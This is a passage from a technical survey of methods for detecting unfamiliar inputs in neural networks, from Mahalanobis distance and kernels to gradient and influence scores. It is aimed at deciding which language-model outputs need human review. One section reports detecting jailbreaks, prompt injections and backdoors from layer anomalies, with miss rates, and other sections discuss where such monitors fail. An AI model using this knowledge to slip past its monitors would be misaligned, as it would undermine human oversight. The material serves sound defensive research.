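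A language model answering open-ended requests has no predefined classes. A developer could group the checked set by task and compute a mean for each group, but people's categories may not match the model's. Clustering the vectors avoids this mismatch but requires choosing the number of clusters. None of the three papers on class means tests either idea on a language model.

### How far the ranking depends on the representation

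Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores across four image datasets, two types of network and several training methods. They trained VGG-13, an older convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer, which processes an image in patches much as a language model processes tokens. They sorted the unfamiliar images into near, mid and far groups using a separate model's measure of similarity.

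| Task | Best scores on VGG-13 | Best scores on the vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors on familiar images | Output probabilities | Output probabilities |
| Near | Raw outputs, before conversion to probabilities | No consistent winner |
| Mid | Mostly the representation's position relative to classes and decision boundaries | Error in rebuilding the representation from its usual patterns of variation |
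| Far | The same kind of position-based score | Mostly the part of the representation that falls outside the usual directions |

The first row is relevant to whether one score can find both unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers. The scores that were best at finding wrong answers used output probabilities rather than distances between representations.

On these small datasets, normalised Mahalanobis distance beat the ordinary version in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the vision transformer, but it was rarely among the leading scores. On ImageNet, it was the best score in 34% of comparisons, more than any other score, while the ordinary version was best in 6%. Whether a study recommends it could therefore depend on which datasets were tested.

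Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how tightly each classifier's representations cluster around their class means, along with related properties. Networks with similar measurements tended to have similar rankings of detectors, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. From these measurements alone, they predicted a shortlist of about eight promising detectors for a convolutional network that the predictor had not seen. The gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap from using the strongest single detector everywhere.

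Part of that improvement comes from having eight attempts, since random shortlists of the same size also beat the single score, though by a smaller margin. On 47 ImageNet models, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones. So the choice of score depends heavily on the model, and we can't yet make that choice reliably from the model's geometry alone. The study covers only image classification, so it offers even less guidance for monitoring language models.

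### Averaging tokens

Language models produce a vector for each token, and these must be combined, or pooled, to give one vector for the whole input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) averages the token vectors in models that summarize or translate text. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance of the average, so that the system can decline to answer when the distance is large. One summarizer trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

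*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows how averaging token vectors can hide differences between texts. Suppose every familiar text has two tokens, with vectors near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every unfamiliar text has two tokens, with vectors near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The average for every text is near (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the two groups, even though the familiar texts' tokens are unlike the unfamiliar texts' tokens.

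Averaging token vectors can also hide an important change in a long conversation. If one word in a 1,000-token log changes from "success" to "error", the change in that token's vector moves the average by only a thousandth as much. The vectors of later tokens may change too, which also affects the average.

AP-OOD replaces the plain average with several weighted ones. It learns a set of query vectors wⱼ and, for each query, gives more weight to the tokens that align with it. The score is

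$$d^2=\sum_j\left(w_j^\top \bar z_j-w_j^\top\mu_j\right)^2$$

where z̄ⱼ is the weighted average over the new input's tokens and μⱼ is the same kind of average over all the reference texts. If every token has equal weight and there are as many queries as numbers in a vector, this becomes ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

Hofmann and colleagues tested a summarizer trained on BBC articles with four sets of unfamiliar text, and an English-to-French translator with eight. They took the vectors from either the input or the model's output. The table gives the share of unfamiliar texts each method missed when it flagged 5% of familiar ones.

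| Method | Summarization, input | Summarization, output | Translation, input | Translation, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis on averages | 39.7% | 41.5% | 80.5% | 84.3% |
| Nearest neighbour on averages | 60.6% | 39.0% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| AP-OOD | 4.7% | 16.3% | 75.3% | 70.4% |

Pooling made a large difference in summarization. Mahalanobis distance missed 92.2% of articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, which resemble the BBC's, while AP-OOD missed 12.9%. In translation, every method missed at least 70%, so better pooling isn't enough on its own. The source of the vectors also matters. Using vectors from the output greatly improved nearest neighbours on summarization but made AP-OOD worse.

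AP-OOD learned its queries from 100,000 reference texts, far more than most teams could check by hand. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed that it works on a small language model of the type now standard, with 160 million parameters, but left large ones to future work. A simpler way to avoid averaging is to use only the last token's vector. In a model that reads from left to right, that vector can draw on all the earlier text, but it may not retain the details a reviewer would care about.

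### One layer or all of them

*At the Edge of Understanding*, which introduced typing errors into simple stories, offers some evidence that the choice of layer matters little. The paper classified texts as normal or abnormal separately at each of a small model's eight layers. Agreement between layers ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But 80% of the words in the abnormal texts had an error, and texts that strange may well stand out at every layer.

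Min and colleagues looked for three kinds of attack on language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and found that the affected layers varied with the kind of attack. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules, caused the largest anomalies in early layers. Prompt injections, which hide instructions in material such as an email, caused the largest anomalies in middle layers. Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker has trained into the model, showed up in the later half of the layers. Min and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, but they used every layer to look for attacks because of it.

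Their method looks at the last token of the prompt and measures how much its vector changes from each layer to the next. If δ is that change at one layer, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each of its numbers over a reference set, the layer's score is

$$s=\left\lVert\frac{\delta-\mu}{\sigma}\right\rVert$$

The method puts the scores from all the layers on a common scale and computes a Mahalanobis distance over them. Each input has only 28 to 48 scores, one per layer, so 200 reference examples are enough to estimate the covariances after a standard correction for small samples.

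The method is therefore feasible with a modest set of checked examples. It flagged every prompt injection that consisted of ordinary text, and on two of the four models it missed fewer than 1% of backdoor attacks on average. On Llama 3 8B it missed 9.4%, or 4.2% excluding one model that had started to misbehave even on clean inputs. It also flagged between 12.5% and 15.7% of ordinary inputs in the backdoor tests, which is more than most review teams could read. Attacks make a model's internal representations unusual, but those of an agent that mistakes a failed call for a successful one may look normal.

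### Counting active features

A sparse autoencoder, the second network that Bohacek and colleagues used to find gaps in benchmarks, can also measure how unusual a single input is. It finds concepts, or features, in a representation x and uses their strengths z to rebuild an approximation of x. Its training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises large total feature strength, so it learns to rebuild familiar representations from few features. Unfamiliar representations tend to need more features or to be rebuilt poorly.

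*At the Edge of Understanding* combines both signs in one score:

$$F(x)=\frac{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{s}+\sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt version x̂, divided by the median error s on the autoencoder's training data. In the second term, pᵢ is the share of the training data on which feature i is active. Rare features raise the score most. A feature active on 1% of the data gets a weight of 4.6, one active on half gets zero, and one active on 90% gets −2.2.

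In the paper's small model, putting a typing error in every word raised the number of active features by nearly 30%. With errors in 20% of words, the combined score separated altered from clean stories with an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.762 for Mahalanobis distance. With errors in 80% of words, the AUROCs were 0.999 and 0.982. The two scores were almost uncorrelated in the harder 20% test, so they may detect different inputs, and a system could gain by using both.

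Results were weaker on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. The scores of clean and misspelled stories overlapped more, probably because the model had seen many typing errors in training. A detector based on the number of extra active features could tell successful jailbreaks from unsuccessful ones with 67.8% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. The count also depends on the type of autoencoder, and it is uninformative for designs that activate a fixed number of features for every token.

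Here each pᵢ comes from the autoencoder's training data. A developer could instead compute each pᵢ from the checked set, though this is untested. Features absent from every checked case would then get the most weight. With 500 checked cases, and 0.5 added to each count to avoid dividing by zero, such a feature would get a weight of about 6.9. A reviewer might also be able to use the features active on a new input to see what is new about it.

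### What it costs

Most of these scores need a lookup and one forward pass (a single run of the input through the model), which the model has to make anyway to answer the request. With 10,000 checked cases and vectors of 4,096 numbers, comparing a new input with every case takes about 41 million multiplications, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion multiplications for each token. At two bytes per number, the stored vectors take up about 82 megabytes.

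*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* notes that approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of stored images. Mahalanobis distance avoids the search but requires the mean and covariance matrix. The method Min and colleagues use on all layers slowed the models they timed by less than 0.1%. AP-OOD is slower than ordinary Mahalanobis distance but still much faster than running the text through the summarizer's encoder. A sparse autoencoder needs about 268 million multiplications per token to compute 65,536 features. It also has to be trained first, although public ones exist for some open models.

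All these methods need access to the model's internals. *At the Edge of Understanding* measured how typing errors reduced the accuracy of two OpenAI models, but could count active features only in models with public weights. Outside auditors of a closed model would need its developer to supply the representations or run the comparison for them.

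## Measuring similarity with kernels

A nearest-neighbour search compares a new input with each checked case separately, so it doesn't show whether ten nearby cases cover ten situations or repeat one. A kernel also measures how similar the checked cases are to one another. Combining both sets of similarities gives a variance that is low near checked cases and rises to a maximum far from them.

### From similarity to variance

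A Gaussian process is a statistical model of an unknown function, such as the quality of an AI system's output on each input. It starts with a bell-shaped range of possible values for every input, and assumes that inputs with a high kernel similarity have similar values. Each observation narrows the range at that input and at similar ones. If X is the checked set, the variance that remains at a new input x is

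$$v(x)=k(x,x)-k(x,X)\,[K+\sigma^2 I]^{-1}\,k(X,x)$$

The first term, k(x,x), is the variance before any checks, and the second is how much the checks reduce it. In the second term, k(x,X) lists the similarity between the new input and each checked case, and k(X,x) is the same list written as a column. K is a table of the similarities among the checked cases, and inverting it discounts cases that resemble each other. The noise σ² is added to the diagonal of K to allow for imprecise checks.

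Suppose the kernel is exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance between two inputs, and the noise variance is 0.1. With one checked case, the variance at distance r from it is 1 − exp(−r²)/1.1. This is 0.09 at the checked case, 0.29 at distance 0.5, 0.67 at distance 1 and about 1.00 at distance 3, where the check no longer helps.

More checks lower the variance further, but by how much depends on where they lie.

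| Checked cases | Variance at the new input |
|---|---|
| One, at distance 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 25 copies of that case | 0.22 |
| Two, at distance 0.5 on opposite sides | 0.09 |

Adding twenty-four extra copies helps less than adding one check on the other side. The coverage formula C(x) given earlier uses only the best match, so it would give all three rows the same score.

The noise can also differ between cases, which is another way to allow for unreliable reviewers. If the single check at distance 0.5 had a noise of 1 instead of 0.1, the variance would be 0.61.

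The verdicts themselves don't appear in the formula. A case that reviewers judged bad lowers the variance exactly as much as one they judged good, so a low variance means only that someone has checked something similar. The Gaussian process also predicts a value, and this does use the verdicts:

$$m(x)=k(x,X)\,[K+\sigma^2 I]^{-1}\,y$$

Here y lists the verdicts, with 1 for good and −1 for bad. At distance 0.5 from a single case, the prediction is 0.80 if the case is good and −0.80 if it is bad, with a variance of 0.29 either way. A review system could send an input to a person if the variance is high or the prediction is low.

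Inverting the table takes time proportional to the cube of the number of cases. This is impractical for the millions of examples in a training set, and many of the methods below were designed to avoid the inversion. For 10,000 checked cases, it takes at most about a trillion multiplications, roughly as many as a model with 8 billion parameters uses to process 125 tokens. The exact formula is therefore practical for most checked sets.

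### Choosing a kernel for representations

The simplest choice is to apply the kernel from the example to one layer's representations. The results depend on the scale of the distances. If representations are typically 50 units apart, almost every new input has a variance near 1. If they are 0.01 apart, every input looks as if it has already been checked. Dividing all distances by a typical distance between checked cases is a reasonable start.

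Normalising the vectors matters too, as Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024) found in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. A detector can rebuild a new vector from those directions alone and use the error as its score. Kernel PCA does the same in the kernel's feature space. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier give the squared error as

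$$e(x)=k(x,x)-\sum_{m=1}^{q}a_m(x)^2$$

where aₘ(x) is the input's position along the m-th direction, and the kernel is adjusted so that the reference data have a mean of zero. Like the Gaussian process variance, this starts from k(x,x) and subtracts what the reference data account for. Kernel PCA subtracts the leading directions completely and ignores the rest. The variance subtracts more of a direction the more the checked cases vary along it.

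Detection was very poor when Fang and colleagues used the plain Gaussian kernel on raw representations, but it worked once they normalised each vector. The table shows averages over four sets of unfamiliar images for a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet, first in the ordinary way and then with contrastive learning, which trains a network to place images of the same class close together.

| Score | Ordinary training: AUROC | Missed | Contrastive training: AUROC | Missed |
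|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.850 | 54.0% | 0.909 | 38.5% |
| Kernel PCA, normalisation only | 0.839 | 58.4% | 0.922 | 35.5% |
| Kernel PCA, normalisation and Gaussian kernel | 0.875 | 48.6% | 0.929 | 32.1% |

The training method mattered more than the choice of score. Kernel PCA also needs less computation than nearest neighbours on large datasets, because it approximates the kernel with a fixed number of random features instead of searching the stored images. In an extended version, *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the errors computed with such approximations were close to the exact ones. But like Mahalanobis distance, kernel PCA returns only a number and no individual cases.

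### The neural tangent kernel

Two inputs can have similar representations and still depend on different parameters. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) compares them through the parameters instead. It is the inner product of the two gradients of the model's output:

$$\Theta(A,B)=\nabla f(A)\cdot\nabla f(B)$$

This is the numerator of the measure Charpiat and colleagues proposed. Influence scores use a related product that also accounts for the curvature of the loss.

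The kernel describes how training on one input moves the output on another. A training step on A changes the parameters by −ηℓ′∇f(A), where η is the step size and ℓ′ is the rate at which the loss rises with the output on A. To a first approximation, the output on B then changes by the dot product of that step with B's own gradient:

$$\Delta f(B)\approx-\eta\,\ell'\,\Theta(A,B)$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, and its gradients are (2, 1) at A, (1, 1) at B and (−1, 2) at C. Moving the parameters by 0.1 times A's gradient raises the output on A by 0.5 and the output on B by 0.3. The output on C doesn't change, because its gradient is at right angles to A's.

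The approximation treats the gradients as constant, which is accurate for a small step. For a whole training run, it is accurate only if the gradients barely change. This happens in the theoretical limit of an infinitely wide network, where each parameter hardly moves. Such a network is equivalent to a much simpler model that predicts from a weighted sum of NTK similarities to the training examples.

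Real networks learn features, which means they change their internal representations during training to suit the task. Their gradients change too. Two inputs that had nothing in common at the start may end up relying on the same parameters. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, point out that infinitely wide models do not reproduce this behaviour, and they use the empirical NTK, which takes its gradients from the trained network. This kernel describes the effects of small changes to that network, but it is a poor guide to the effects of a long fine-tuning run, because the kernel itself would change during the run.

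Engel and colleagues tested whether simple models built on approximations of this kernel reproduce a network's outputs. The two sets of outputs were consistently correlated, including for an image classifier and for BERT-base, a small language model that they trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The kernel uses the gradient of an output, not of a loss, so it doesn't require a correct answer for the new input. For a language model, the output could be the log-probability of its reply. *HalluGuard* (2026) applied the NTK to language models to detect false statements.

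Storage is a serious obstacle. One gradient from a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so 10,000 checked cases would need 160 terabytes. Engel and colleagues multiply each gradient by a random matrix that compresses it to 10,240 numbers and roughly preserves dot products. The 10,000 compressed gradients would take about 205 megabytes. But multiplying one gradient by the matrix directly takes about as much arithmetic as running the model on 10,000 tokens.

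### Detectors built on gradients

GradPCA makes gradients cheaper to use by storing one average per class. Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, which appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, rely on a pattern known as NTK alignment. In a well-trained classifier, gradients from the same class point in similar directions, while those from different classes have little in common. The class averages can then stand in for the whole training set. The method has four steps:

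1. Average the gradients of the training images in each class.
2. Subtract the overall mean, and find the main directions in which the class averages differ. By default, keep enough directions to account for 99% of the variance.
3. Compute the new image's gradient, subtract the same mean, and divide the length of the part that lies along those directions by the total length.
4. Flag the image if this ratio is low.

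By default, GradPCA computes gradients only for the last hidden layer and combines the classifier's outputs into one number.

Seleznova and colleagues prove that if part of an input's gradient lies outside the directions spanned by gradients from familiar data, the input must be unfamiliar, provided the gradient varies continuously. An unfamiliar input can still have a gradient that lies entirely within those directions, and if familiar gradients span every direction, the method detects nothing. If the checked set is small, many ordinary inputs could have gradients that fall largely outside the directions it covers, because a few hundred gradients span very little of a space with millions of dimensions.

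They tested the method on publicly available networks, some trained from scratch and others pretrained on a larger, more general image collection and then fine-tuned. The table gives average AUROC. DICE discards the network's less important weights before scoring, and GAIA-Z looks for abnormal internal activity.

| Score | CIFAR-100, pretrained | CIFAR-100, from scratch | ImageNet, pretrained | ImageNet, from scratch |
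|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradPCA | 0.940 | 0.860 | 0.821 | 0.902 |
| DICE | 0.932 | 0.828 | 0.706 | 0.917 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.922 | 0.839 | 0.730 | 0.613 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.907 | 0.837 | 0.747 | 0.436 |
| Highest output probability | 0.821 | 0.821 | 0.617 | 0.715 |
| GAIA-Z | 0.640 | 0.886 | 0.687 | 0.727 |

GradPCA ranked first or second among these scores in every column, while several others did well in one setting and badly in another. Seleznova and colleagues attribute much of this variation to pretraining. Scores that measure departure from a regular pattern, such as GradPCA, nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance, tend to rank higher on pretrained networks, while scores designed to detect abnormal behaviour tend to rank higher on networks trained from scratch.

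This finding is about how the methods rank against each other, since GradPCA's AUROC on ImageNet was lower with the pretrained network. The paired networks also differed in depth, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. Because large language models are pretrained, the finding favours scores that measure departure from a pattern for them, but all the tests used images.

GradPCA processed more than 100 ImageNet images per second, but its memory use grows with the number of classes. Like other scores based on class means, it also needs classes, which open-ended requests don't have. The GradPCA-Batch variant computes the kernel directly from a batch of examples, so it could use the checked set as that batch, though nobody has reported trying this.

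TULiP estimates a similar distance without computing any gradients. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *TULiP*, imagine that someone disturbs a network slightly before training ends and then lets training finish. Training restores the outputs on the training data, but elsewhere a difference may remain. If training follows the linear approximation and fits the training data almost perfectly, the difference at a new input z is at most

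$$C\,\min_{x}\lVert\nabla f(z)-\nabla f(x)\rVert+\text{a constant}$$

where x ranges over the training inputs and C is the same for every z. The limit therefore depends on the distance from z to its nearest neighbour among the training gradients. The square of that distance can be written entirely in terms of the NTK, as Θ(z,z) + Θ(x,x) − 2Θ(z,x).

To avoid the search, Zhang and colleagues derive a second limit that requires only the trained network. They add random noise to all the parameters ten times and estimate Θ(z,z) by averaging the squared change in the output. They then change the parameters once more, along the line from the typical starting parameters to the trained ones, to replace the comparison with the training data. The method combines these results into an estimate of uncertainty and rescales the ten noisy outputs so that their spread matches it. The final score is the entropy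 of the average of the resulting probabilities, which is high when no class is much more probable than the others. The method needs about a dozen forward passes per input and a small set of familiar examples to set the scale.

On the OpenOOD benchmark, TULiP detected unfamiliar images better than the entropy of the model's ordinary output did in every setting, but usually only slightly. For unfamiliar images that resemble the training data, AUROC rose from 0.881 to 0.894 on CIFAR-10, from 0.806 to 0.808 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.766 to 0.784 on ImageNet. For very different images on ImageNet, it rose from 0.862 to 0.889. ASH, which removes part of the network's internal activity, scored higher on those images, at 0.957. But ASH was less dependable. On a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe, its AUROC for similar images was 0.360, compared with 0.668 for TULiP.

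TULiP's shortcut relies on the information that the trained parameters hold about the training data, so it can't use the checked set as its reference. The nearest-neighbour version could, but it would require computing and storing gradients.

### An output layer that responds to distance

An ordinary classifier's confidence doesn't depend on how far an input is from its training data, so it can confidently label a dog a truck. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) is a way of training a network to avoid this. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) describe it in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, which expands *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). They prove that if inputs far from the training data could have any label, giving every class equal probability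 minimizes the worst-case loss there. SNGP's predictions approach equal probabilities as distance from the training data grows.

The method starts with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch differences between inputs. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. At each training step, if the norm exceeds a bound c, the program scales the matrix down so that its norm equals c.

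The output layer then turns the final representation h into D random features:

$$\phi(h)=\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{D}}\,\cos(Wh+b)$$

W and b are random and stay fixed during training, and s² sets the overall size of the variance. The dot product of two feature lists φ(h) approximates a Gaussian kernel between the two representations. The layer's output is g = φ(h)·β, and training adjusts β in the usual way.

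In the last pass over the training data, the program also builds a covariance matrix Σ. For a model with two classes, its inverse is

$$\Sigma^{-1}=\tau I+\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top$$

where pᵢ is the predicted probability for example i and τ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. Each example reduces the variance along its own direction φᵢ. For a new input, the uncertainty is

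$$u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}$$

The model divides g by u before converting it to a probability. λ is often set to π/8. With that value and g = 3, the probability is 95% when the variance φᵀΣφ is near zero and 73% when the variance is 20.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds SNGP to a language model that predicts which of two replies people will prefer, and uses u to decide when to consult a stronger judge. The paper distinguishes two kinds of doubt. If g is near zero, people might be split between the replies, and another judge may not help much. If u is high, the model was trained on few similar comparisons, and a better-informed judge might help.

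SNGP measures distance from the training data, but a developer could rebuild Σ from the checked set instead. The developer would then have to replace the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), perhaps with the reviewer's reliability. The factor gives an example on which the model is 99% sure about a twenty-fifth of the weight of one on which it is undecided, yet a person's check of a confident output is no less informative. Because Σ⁻¹ is a sum, the system could add a term after each new check and subtract it when the check expires. This approach is untested, but it would take little compute. With 1,024 features, the setting used in *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, each new input takes about 5 million multiplications, regardless of how many cases evaluators have checked.

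Using a fixed number of features reduces accuracy. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, trained SNGP on data with a gap in the middle. Its uncertainty in the gap was high with 1,000 examples, but with a million it was almost as low as where there were data, because a limited number of features leaves only a limited number of directions to be uncertain about. A checked set is usually much smaller, and the exact formula avoids the problem.

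Assessments of SNGP are mixed. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, ranks it among the strongest single-model methods and judges it as good as an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks. But when van Amersfoort and colleagues tested how well networks trained on CIFAR-10 could detect photographs of house numbers, SNGP's AUROC was 0.940, compared with 0.932 for an ordinary network and 0.967 for an ensemble of five.

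In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested 17 methods on tables of real inputs with artificial targets, for which they could calculate the correct uncertainty. SNGP was one of the two that came closest to it. Most of the others tracked the variance but missed errors caused by a systematically wrong model.

### When the network merges different inputs

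When a network maps different inputs to the same point, which researchers call feature collapse, a kernel computed from its representations can't separate them. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) illustrates this with a network trained only on cats and dogs. In the middle layers, the representation of a mouse still differs from that of a cat. By the last layer before the output, the difference has almost disappeared, and the network confidently labels the mouse a cat. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that feature collapse can cause both distance and density scores to fail.

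Training a network together with a Gaussian process can make collapse worse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show that the usual training objective includes a penalty that shrinks as the representations line up with one another, so training rewards the network for discarding differences. On the house-number test, one such method classified 93.6% of familiar images correctly but had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance. With spectral normalisation and a different architecture, its AUROC rose to 0.959, and a second method's rose from 0.876 to 0.958. Because the architecture changed too, these results don't isolate the effect of spectral normalisation.

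The theory behind the remedy applies to networks made of residual blocks, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. If each correction changes the distance between two inputs by at most a fraction α of that distance, and α is below 1, then each block keeps at least 1 − α of the distance. The blocks therefore can't map different inputs to the same point, but the guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With α = 0.5, ten blocks could shrink a distance to about a thousandth of what it was.

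In practice, developers set looser limits. Van Amersfoort and colleagues bound the spectral norm at 3, and *probly* uses 6, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Liu and colleagues argue that strictly preserving distances is impossible when a network compresses its input, and probably undesirable, since a very tight bound stops the blocks from learning much.

The measured benefits of such constraints are uncertain. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) found no strong correlation between their strength and the detection of OOD inputs. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) compared ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without spectral normalisation. For an ordinary network, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images was 0.884 in both cases, and for house numbers it was 0.941 with normalisation and 0.945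 without.

Collapse is especially harmful to a review system when the network merges cases it should treat differently. Suppose the to-do assistant maps a failed call and a successful one to the same point in its last layer. It will then reply "added" to both, and if the successful call has been checked, any kernel at that layer will treat the failed one as checked too. Spectral normalisation may not help, because it preserves distances between inputs, and the logs of the two calls may differ by only one word.

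An earlier layer may still separate them. Jimenez and Katzfuss choose a layer without retraining the network. They rule out layers where the variance within classes is less than 20% of the total, then pick the remaining layer where assigning each image to the nearest class mean is most accurate. They report that this matches or beats methods that require retraining. Gradients for the parameters of early layers could also preserve the difference, though GradPCA may lose it because it uses only the last hidden layer by default.

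Before choosing a layer, a developer can test for collapse by comparing pairs of inputs that need different replies, such as a failed call and a successful one, with pairs that differ only in wording. If a layer's kernel gives both kinds of pair the same similarity, a reviewer can't use it to find failed calls that nobody has checked.

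## Measuring similarity with influence scores

The neural tangent kernel equally weights every direction in which a model's parameters could move. But training leaves some directions almost free and tightly constrains others, because moving along those would spoil the model's answers on many examples. Influence scores account for this difference. They come from statistics, where they measure how a model would change if one training example had counted for slightly more or less.

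### The classical influence function

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, derive the answer, which takes four steps.

1. Assume that training has found the parameters with the lowest average loss. The gradient of the average loss is then zero.
2. Give one training example z a small extra weight ε. At the old parameters, the gradient is now ε∇L(z), so they are no longer the best ones.
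3. Move the parameters until the gradient is zero again. The distance depends on how quickly the gradient changes along the way, which the Hessian H describes. This is a table of the second derivatives of the average loss, or its curvature. The required move is −εH⁻¹∇L(z).
4. Take the dot product of this move with the gradient of the loss on a test input. This gives the change in the test loss.

Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on the test input:

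$$I(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

A negative value means extra weight on z lowers the test loss, so z helps the model on that input, while a positive value means z hurts it. Removing one of n examples is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the formula estimates the effect of removal without retraining the model.

Suppose a model has two parameters that don't interact, with curvatures of 4 and 0.25, and both inputs have the gradient (1, 1). In a plain dot product, each parameter contributes 1. The influence formula divides each contribution by the parameter's curvature and makes it negative, which gives −0.25 and −4. The second, loosely constrained parameter therefore supplies almost all of the total of −4.25.

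### Why the formula is unstable and costly

Dividing by curvature makes influence scores unreliable when the curvature is close to zero. If the second curvature were 0.0025, the influence would be about −400. If it were −0.01, the influence would be about +100, and a helpful example would look harmful.

Deep networks have many such directions. Different parameter settings can compute the same function, so the loss is flat between them and H has no inverse. Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, which leaves some curvatures negative. The usual remedy replaces H with an approximation that has no negative curvatures and adds a constant λ to each curvature, which is called damping. But the result depends on λ. With curvatures of 4 and 0.0025, the influence is −10.0 if λ is 0.1 and −80.2 if λ is 0.01.

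The other obstacle is the Hessian's size, which would be 128 billion gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes per number. A widely used approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and approximates that layer's part of the Hessian using two much smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the two tables hold about 34 million numbers instead of 281 trillion. This simplification introduces errors that more data can't remove.

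Even good approximations don't accurately predict what retraining would do. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), influence functions approximate a more limited response, in which the model stays close to its current state. They may also miss redundancy. If a model learns the same thing from fifty sentences, removing one has almost no effect, but removing all fifty would change what it learns. These problems matter less for a review system, which only has to detect whether two inputs depend on the same parameters.

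It matters more whether inputs with a high influence score share the property a reviewer cares about. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this with pairs of small language models. In each pair, one model was trained on a full collection of text, and the other on the same collection without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For test sentences that only the model trained on everything got right, they ranked the training sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct version than an incorrect one.

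Among the ten most influential sentences, up to 86% had the right pattern for phrases like "there are few cars", but at most 30% did for words like "himself", even though a simple keyword search found sentences with that pattern every time. For facts that link two things, such as Paris and France, at most 35% had the right pattern. One method's top sentences for a model trained on Wikipedia usually mentioned only one of the two. Similarly, a new refund request could have a high influence score with a checked one because both mention the same airline, even if only one involves a failed tool call.

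### Sampling nearby parameters

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian by varying the parameters and recording how the losses respond. Their program starts from the trained parameters and takes many small steps. Each step combines a move that lowers the loss on a random batch of data, a pull back towards the trained parameters and some random noise. The program therefore wanders among nearby settings at which the model still performs well. At each one, it records the loss on every example of interest. The Bayesian influence is the negative covariance of two examples' losses:

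$$\text{BIF}(z,z')=-\text{Cov}_w\left[\ell(z;w),\,\ell(z';w)\right]$$

Here w is the sampled parameters. If two examples' losses rise and fall together as w changes, the examples depend on the same parameters. The program moves w furthest in flat directions, so those directions contribute most, as in the classical formula. To a first approximation, the two methods give the same answer when the classical one uses damping.

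Kreer and colleagues checked their scores by retraining a small image classifier, with about two million parameters, on many random subsets of its data. The scores predicted the resulting losses about as well as EK-FAC did, but took around five times as long to compute. On the largest language models they timed, sampling was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC for a small set of queries, because EK-FAC has to process each layer's tables before scoring. With more queries, this initial processing would add less time per query.

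The evidence on accuracy is weaker for language models. Sampling predicted the effects of retraining less well than EK-FAC did on a language model with 14 million parameters. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling properly from such models. The scores also depend on the strength of the pull and the amount of noise, which there is no established way to choose. Still, the scores can link words that look different but mean the same. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the loss on "She" moved with the loss on the French "elle", and the loss on "3" with the loss on "three".

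The loss kernel that Adam and colleagues used to separate addition from division is the same covariance without the minus sign. It compares any two inputs, whether or not either was in the training data. Dividing by the spread of each loss turns it into a correlation between −1 and 1:

$$R(z,z')=\frac{K(z,z')}{\sqrt{K(z,z)\,K(z',z')}}$$

In theory, two inputs have a covariance of zero if the model handles them with entirely separate parameters. R is also a valid kernel, so a developer could use it in the Gaussian process formulas given earlier, although this is untested.

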